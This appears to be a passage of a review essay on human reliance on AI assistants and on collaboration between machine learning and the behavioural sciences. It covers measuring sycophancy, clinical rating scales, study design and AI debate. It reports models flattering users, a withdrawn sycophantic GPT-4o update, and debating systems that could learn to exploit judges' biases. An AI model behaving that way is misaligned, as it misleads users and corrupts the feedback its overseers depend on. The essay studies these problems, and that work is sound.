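Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This fits the results of Cheng and colleagues, and OpenAI had added this kind of rating to its training. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes gave the more disempowering of two replies the higher score, so training a preference model to favour these qualities does not guarantee that it will discourage disempowering replies.

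Among conversations that users submitted as feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unknown. The models, the people who send feedback, or the subjects they discuss may have changed.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers have written rules about some of these outcomes. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter users or encourage them to rely on it when this is not in their interest. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said that they want to improve. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while also caring that the person has other sources of support.

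Under the constitution, people can also rely on sources they cannot check themselves, such as a doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as the source is reliable and their trust responds to how reliable it is. This is close to what human-factors research calls appropriate reliance.

A written rule doesn't guarantee how a model will behave. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, which had flattered users, OpenAI noted that its Model Spec, the company's written principles for how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

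A developer can test only part of this by reading a model's replies. The endorsement rate used by Cheng and colleagues can show whether a new version flatters people more than the old one, and the ratings used by Sharma and colleagues can find risky conversations. But the same reply, such as a complete program, may be right for one person and wrong for another. A developer has to ask people whether, on reflection, they endorse their reliance, and has to test them without the assistant to find out whether they have kept a skill. In 2025 OpenAI said that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its launch tests. If launch tests lack such measures, a model can pass them without anyone knowing whether it follows these rules.

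### Who should decide which reliance is good

A developer who trains a model on later outcomes may be overriding what users want. Adults choose to eat badly, avoid exercise and take advice from flattering friends, and a company that withholds an answer for someone's own good is treating them like a child. Ratings come from the users themselves, whereas someone at the company has to decide which later outcomes count as good. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users' approval of disempowering conversations might reflect a lasting wish to defer, and that people can choose to defer without harm. They also warn that an AI which replaces a person's values with its own risks disempowering that person, even if the intention is good.

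The objection is strongest when an assistant refuses a request or gives less help than it could. It is weaker when the assistant only stops flattering, because a person who hears an honest opinion about a quarrel can still ignore it and refuse to apologise. Flattery can also harm people who never agreed to it, such as the friend who does not get an apology, so the user's approval is not enough to justify it. A company that trains on ratings is also deciding what to encourage.

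For most other cases, the developer can ask people what kind of reliance they would endorse. An assistant could ask a programmer whether they want to learn a new tool or only need a working program. The drop in quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment would matter far more to someone who has to maintain the code for years than to someone who will never use it again. Developers could also let users choose between several default personalities, as OpenAI has proposed. But someone who chooses an agreeable personality may want a kinder tone without wanting worse advice.

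Users' answers depend on when the developer asks them and what they know at the time. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described the sycophantic model as fair or objective, so people may endorse advice because it has misled them. They may also misjudge their own habits. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people's accounts of how carefully they check AI were a poor guide to their behaviour.

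Asking people again later would give better evidence than having them rate a reply they have just read, because by then they could judge their reliance by its results. A developer could ask people about their goals at the start, assign those who agree to different versions of the assistant, and return after a month. People who had wanted to learn would take a short test without AI. Those who had asked for personal advice would report what they did, see how another version would have replied, and say whether they would want the same kind of advice again. Such a study would miss people who drop out, and some participants would still endorse advice that had harmed them.

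## How the disciplines work together

To find out whether people still endorse their reliance on an assistant after a month, a team has to train several versions of the assistant and run a long study of human behaviour. Few researchers have the expertise to do both, so machine-learning researchers work with psychologists, cognitive scientists, clinicians and specialists in human-computer interaction, who may run experiments, supply theories, write rating scales or advise product teams.

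### Testing people before training a model

Some training methods depend on a human ability that behavioural scientists can test in advance. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) makes this point about *debate*, a proposed way to train AI systems on questions that people can't answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The method works only if honest arguments usually win. Debate helps judges who are good enough reach answers they could not have found alone, but otherwise the systems learn to exploit the judges' biases.

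In 2019, language models could not hold such debates, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play both debaters. The researchers must know the right answer, the judge must find the wrong one plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. The debaters' manner should not reveal who is lying.

Informal trials showed how hard it is to meet these conditions. In one, two debaters saw a photograph and argued over whether it showed a cat or a dog. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew and the one pixel each could reveal at the end. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could also catch the liar by asking both debaters to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is hard for a person who is inventing them but might be easy for an AI.

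In another trial, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the lay judge believed the dishonest debater after misunderstanding the question. In a second debate, on a different question, the researchers let the judges ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest debater. Two debates can't show that the judges' questions made the difference, but they suggested a format to test properly.

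Irving and Askell worried most that human debaters who lie badly would make debate look safer than it would be with AI debaters. Current language models can argue in ordinary prose, so people no longer need to play the debaters, but researchers still have to test the judges. In a companion post, Irving and Askell wrote that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists for this research.

### Building a theory of the user into a system

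Cognitive scientists can also contribute to the system itself. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) proposes systems that contain explicit models of the user and the task. One example, WatChat, answers programmers' questions about why a program behaved unexpectedly. It infers which misconception would have led the programmer to expect something else, then gives an explanation that corrects it.

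The inference uses Bayes' rule, which combines how common each misconception is with how well it explains the question. Suppose a programmer asks why changing one list also changed another. She may believe that giving a list a second name makes a copy of it, or she may know that it doesn't but have forgotten that an earlier line did this. If the two are equally common, and the first would lead to this question 40% of the time and the second 10%, then:

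probability of the first = (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8

The system would therefore explain how copying works. But the calculation covers only the misconceptions the system can represent. If the programmer actually has a third, the system may still assign an 80% probability to the first.

Another example, CLIPS, infers a shared goal from what people do and say. If someone kneading dough asks for help with the vegetables, it can infer that they are making pizza and choose suitable vegetables. For each possible goal, a language model estimates how likely a person with that goal would be to use those words, and the explicit part of the system does the rest of the reasoning. These examples show that engineers can build such systems, but not that people make better decisions with them than with an ordinary language model.

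### Writing and applying rating scales

Many effects of an assistant's replies can't be checked against a right answer, so developers need experts to define a good reply. Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) did this for emotional support in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*. They wanted to know whether a model helps people reflect and decide, or does it for them.

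Three experts in clinical psychology wrote a scale with 20 items. Five describe the user's message, ten describe qualities of the reply, such as how directive it is, and five are yes-or-no warning signs. Seven graduate students in clinical programmes then learned to apply the scale. They rated a shared set of replies, discussed their disagreements in a workshop and rated the set again. The researchers excluded one student, whose agreement with the experts was the lowest and fell in the second round. The other six agreed with the experts on 78.8% of ratings.

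Some of this agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report *kappa*, which corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If raters agree 80% of the time and would agree 40% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.67. On a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement, the six students averaged 0.65 for the items on users' messages and 0.67 for those on replies. The project took 218 hours of expert and reviewer time.

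The reviewers applied the scale to replies from five language models to real counselling conversations. All five asked fewer open questions as the conversations went on. Badawi and Dolatabadi (2026), in *When AI helps too much*, stress that the scale describes replies and does not diagnose users. The scale also follows principles of psychotherapy in treating directive advice as a risk, although some people may need a direct answer. The next step would be to test whether people who receive low-scoring replies cope and decide better on their own.

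OpenAI has used clinicians' judgments to change ChatGPT. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated the models' replies and advised on the company's approach. In one of its guides, the company distinguishes healthy use from emotional reliance, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships or obligations. Experts compared 507 replies from difficult conversations of this kind and found 42% fewer undesired replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

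The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time across the topics they rated. If each had judged half of the replies undesirable, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.42 to 0.54. So experts' average ratings can be useful to a developer even though the experts often disagree about a particular reply. OpenAI used its guides both to train the model and to track its performance, so part of the improvement may come from following the guides more closely rather than from helping users more. The company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models, which would fill a gap it had acknowledged earlier in 2025.

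### Turning findings into guidance

Few product teams have time to read dozens of papers on reliance, so researchers also condense the findings into advice. Passi and colleagues turned their review for Microsoft into suggestions for explaining what a system can do, helping users check answers, conveying uncertainty and prompting people to think. They warn that adopting every suggestion at once can backfire by demanding too much of users. They advise teams to test each one with real users doing the relevant task.

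Two experiments they cite show why such tests are necessary. Both highlighted words or pieces of code to which a language model had assigned a low probability. The highlighting more than doubled accuracy for people researching cars, especially when the model was wrong, but had no clear benefit for programmers. Programmers worked faster and made more targeted changes when the highlighting instead marked code that was likely to need editing. A team that followed only the general advice to convey uncertainty could have chosen the version that didn't help programmers.

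### A joint project from start to finish

In an invented example, a company sells an assistant that answers small-business owners' tax questions. Complaints suggest that owners often act on wrong answers, and an engineer notices that the assistant's answers sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong.

A psychologist runs a pilot in which 40 owners each see ten recorded answers, four of them wrong. The owners accept 60% of the wrong answers. In interviews, several say they took the confident wording as a sign that the assistant had checked the rules. The team also finds two badly worded questions during the pilot and replaces them.

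The team then preregisters its main test. Before collecting data, it records the hypothesis, the measure, the number of participants and the planned analysis, so that nobody can pick the most flattering result afterwards. The hypothesis is that a new version will reduce the acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 50%. The number of people needed is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

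Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). With unrounded values, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per group if each person makes one decision about a wrong answer.

The number of participants a study needs depends heavily on the size of the effect. Passi and colleagues cite an experiment in which background information reduced agreement with wrong answers from 61% to 47%. Detecting a fall of that size takes about 195 people per group, while detecting a fall from 60% to 55% takes about 1,530.

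The team can recruit fewer people if each judges several wrong answers, but someone who accepts one is likely to accept others, so each extra decision adds less information. If *m* is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between them:

people per group = number needed with one decision each × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ m

With four decisions and a correlation of 0.3, the team needs 385 × 1.9 ÷ 4, or about 183 people per group.

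Meanwhile, the machine-learning researchers change the assistant's training so that it loses reward for unwarranted certainty, a change that Ibrahim and colleagues suggest exploring. They check that the new version is as accurate as the old one, which is right 90% of the time. The psychologist chooses the test's wrong answers from questions that both versions get wrong in the same way. Otherwise, people might reject more of the new version's errors only because they were easier to spot. The team saves the answers, assigns people to a version at random and runs the test.

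Suppose the acceptance of wrong answers falls to 50%, as predicted, and the acceptance of right answers falls from 80% to 78%. If customers respond in the same way, 1,000 answers would lead to these results:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 50 |
| Right answers accepted | 720 | 702 |

With the new version, people accept ten fewer errors but reject 18 more right answers. Releasing it makes sense only if accepting an error does more than 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. In this case it probably does, because an error may lead to a fine, while an owner who doubts a right answer can ask an accountant. The company should agree on the ratio of these harms before it sees the results.

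A test large enough to check the hypothesis can still be too small to support the release decision. Detecting a fall from 80% to 78% takes about 6,500 decisions about right answers in each group, even if the decisions are independent. The company could show each participant many more right answers, or release the new version to a small share of customers first and compare them with the rest.

In *Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Zhao, Ziems and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies have their product, business, design, research, legal and risk teams share responsibility for a model throughout its development. They do not compare the results of this arrangement with those of others.

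OpenAI's work on emotional reliance is a close real-world counterpart to this project. The company defined the problem, measured it, consulted experts, changed the model and measured again. It published ratings of replies and estimates from real conversations, but no randomised comparison of how users behaved.

### Obstacles and attempts to remove them

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about research with human participants, and interviewed 17 of them. In every discipline analysed, researchers valued such work more than they practised it. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated lack of time as the greatest obstacle (2.6), followed by lack of funding (2.3), participants (1.8) and collaborators (1.7).

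One interviewee lost a grant and could not run a study estimated to cost $300,000. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. These are very different kinds of study, but the difference in cost helps explain why researchers often choose a benchmark over an experiment with people.

Effects on careers and publication scored only about 1 on average, so different academic rewards seem to be a smaller obstacle for most of these researchers. But they matter a great deal to some. One student's adviser cared mainly about benchmark results, so the student planned to fit social questions into a PhD that would still look like ordinary AI research. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, so machine-learning researchers in general may be even less involved in human research.

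*Models change faster than researchers can study them.* Frequent updates can make a study impossible to repeat, as *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) warns. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis on evaluating generative AI, describes archiving snapshots at the time of the research to deal with this. Experimenters can similarly save a model's answers and show them to new participants. Others can then check the original result, but not whether it holds for the next model. The self-updating meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues helps summarize new experiments faster, but researchers still have to run those experiments.

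Researchers can also choose questions whose answers are likely to last. Irving and Askell expected that comparisons, such as whether one debate format is better than another, would carry over to future systems more reliably than an exact success rate. They also argued that humans will stay the same even if algorithms change. That is plausible for basic limits on attention and memory, but less so for reliance, because people's habits change as they gain experience with AI.

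*Convenient participants differ from real users.* Crowd workers and students are easy to recruit, but some researchers Bo and colleagues interviewed doubted that studying these groups provides relevant evidence. Recruiting specialists is slow, and one interviewee had to recruit again after fraudulent applicants responded. Another said that a field study might take ten times as long and still be smaller. A team could compromise by running the main experiment with crowd workers and repeating its most important comparison with a smaller group of real users.

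Companies hold the best data, their records of conversations, and can train new versions of their models, which most outside researchers can't do. Interviewees wanted access to such data but questioned whether research by companies with products to sell is neutral. Companies and non-profits may also lack a formal ethics review. One non-profit deals with this by funding student fellowships at universities.

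Companies can also fund outside work. OpenAI's grant programme supported the study by Badawi and colleagues, but OpenAI's model still received the highest overall risk score of the five models for replies to single messages. One unfavourable result can't show that such funding never influences research, but the researchers published their data and code, so others can check the analysis.

Meetings can help researchers find collaborators. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day workshop for 70 people, about half from machine learning and half from the social sciences. Two experts from different fields led each discussion, and mixed groups rotated between topics. The workshop produced a shared research agenda, but an agenda is weak evidence of lasting collaboration. One of the researchers interviewed by Bo and colleagues felt that similar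 efforts at their conference had not quite worked.

More collaboration also does not always improve research. Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", in which a team adds human participants to make its work seem valid without designing a study that answers its research question.

### Cognitive theory or more data

Researchers also disagree about how much a system should rely on theories of human thinking. The question arises because each answer can change how a person treats the next one. Chen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who relies on an assistant, becomes cautious after some wrong suggestions and relaxes again once it proves reliable. They propose to train for the whole interaction:

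value of an interaction = sum over all steps of reward(situation, person's action, AI's action, history)

To use this objective, a developer has to predict what the person will do next. The prediction can come from an explicit theory or from a model trained on many examples of human behaviour.

Collins and colleagues favour building theory into models. They argue that training on ever more text and feedback has produced systems that imitate people fluently without reliably reasoning about what a person knows or wants. An explicit model of the person has parts that people can inspect and correct, and it can represent its own uncertainty. It may also predict behaviour that nobody has recorded yet. For instance, the cost-benefit account of checking predicts how users will respond to a more accurate system before there are any records of its use.

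The case for relying on data is that the available theory may be too weak or wrong. At the workshop Chen and colleagues describe, the barrier participants named most often was a lack of theory about how people and AI interact. Bansal and colleagues, for example, assumed in their training method that users are perfectly rational, which real people are not. Learning from records can do better, as when Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a simulator fitted to real users' messages. The language-model failures that Collins and colleagues cite also date from 2024 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about what current models can't do.

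More data helps only if it records the right thing, and chat logs and thumbs-up ratings contain little information about people's later decisions. Even a developer who wants to learn everything from data can use theory to decide what to record, such as a person's answer before they see the model's advice.

A system can also combine explicit and learned models. CLIPS, for example, uses a language model to interpret people's words and an explicit model to reason about their goals. Designers therefore have to decide which parts of a system to specify and which parts it should learn.

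Another response is to measure how well people and models perform together and judge methods by that result. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that strong benchmarks of this kind would encourage developers to improve joint performance by any means, including new training methods and better data. It rejects the objection that this work belongs only to human-computer interaction, since it also raises technical questions about training and adapting models. But each new model would need new tests with people, which brings back the problems of cost and time. A developer who used simulated users instead would have to assume how real people behave, which is the question in dispute.

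To compare the approaches directly, researchers could adapt one copy of an assistant using an explicit theory of its users and another copy using records of their behaviour, with the same budget for each. They would test both with new people, then change which kinds of question the assistants get wrong and test them again. If the theory captures something general about reliance, the first assistant should lose less of its benefit after the change than the second. If the second does as well or better, developers would have less reason to build the theory in.
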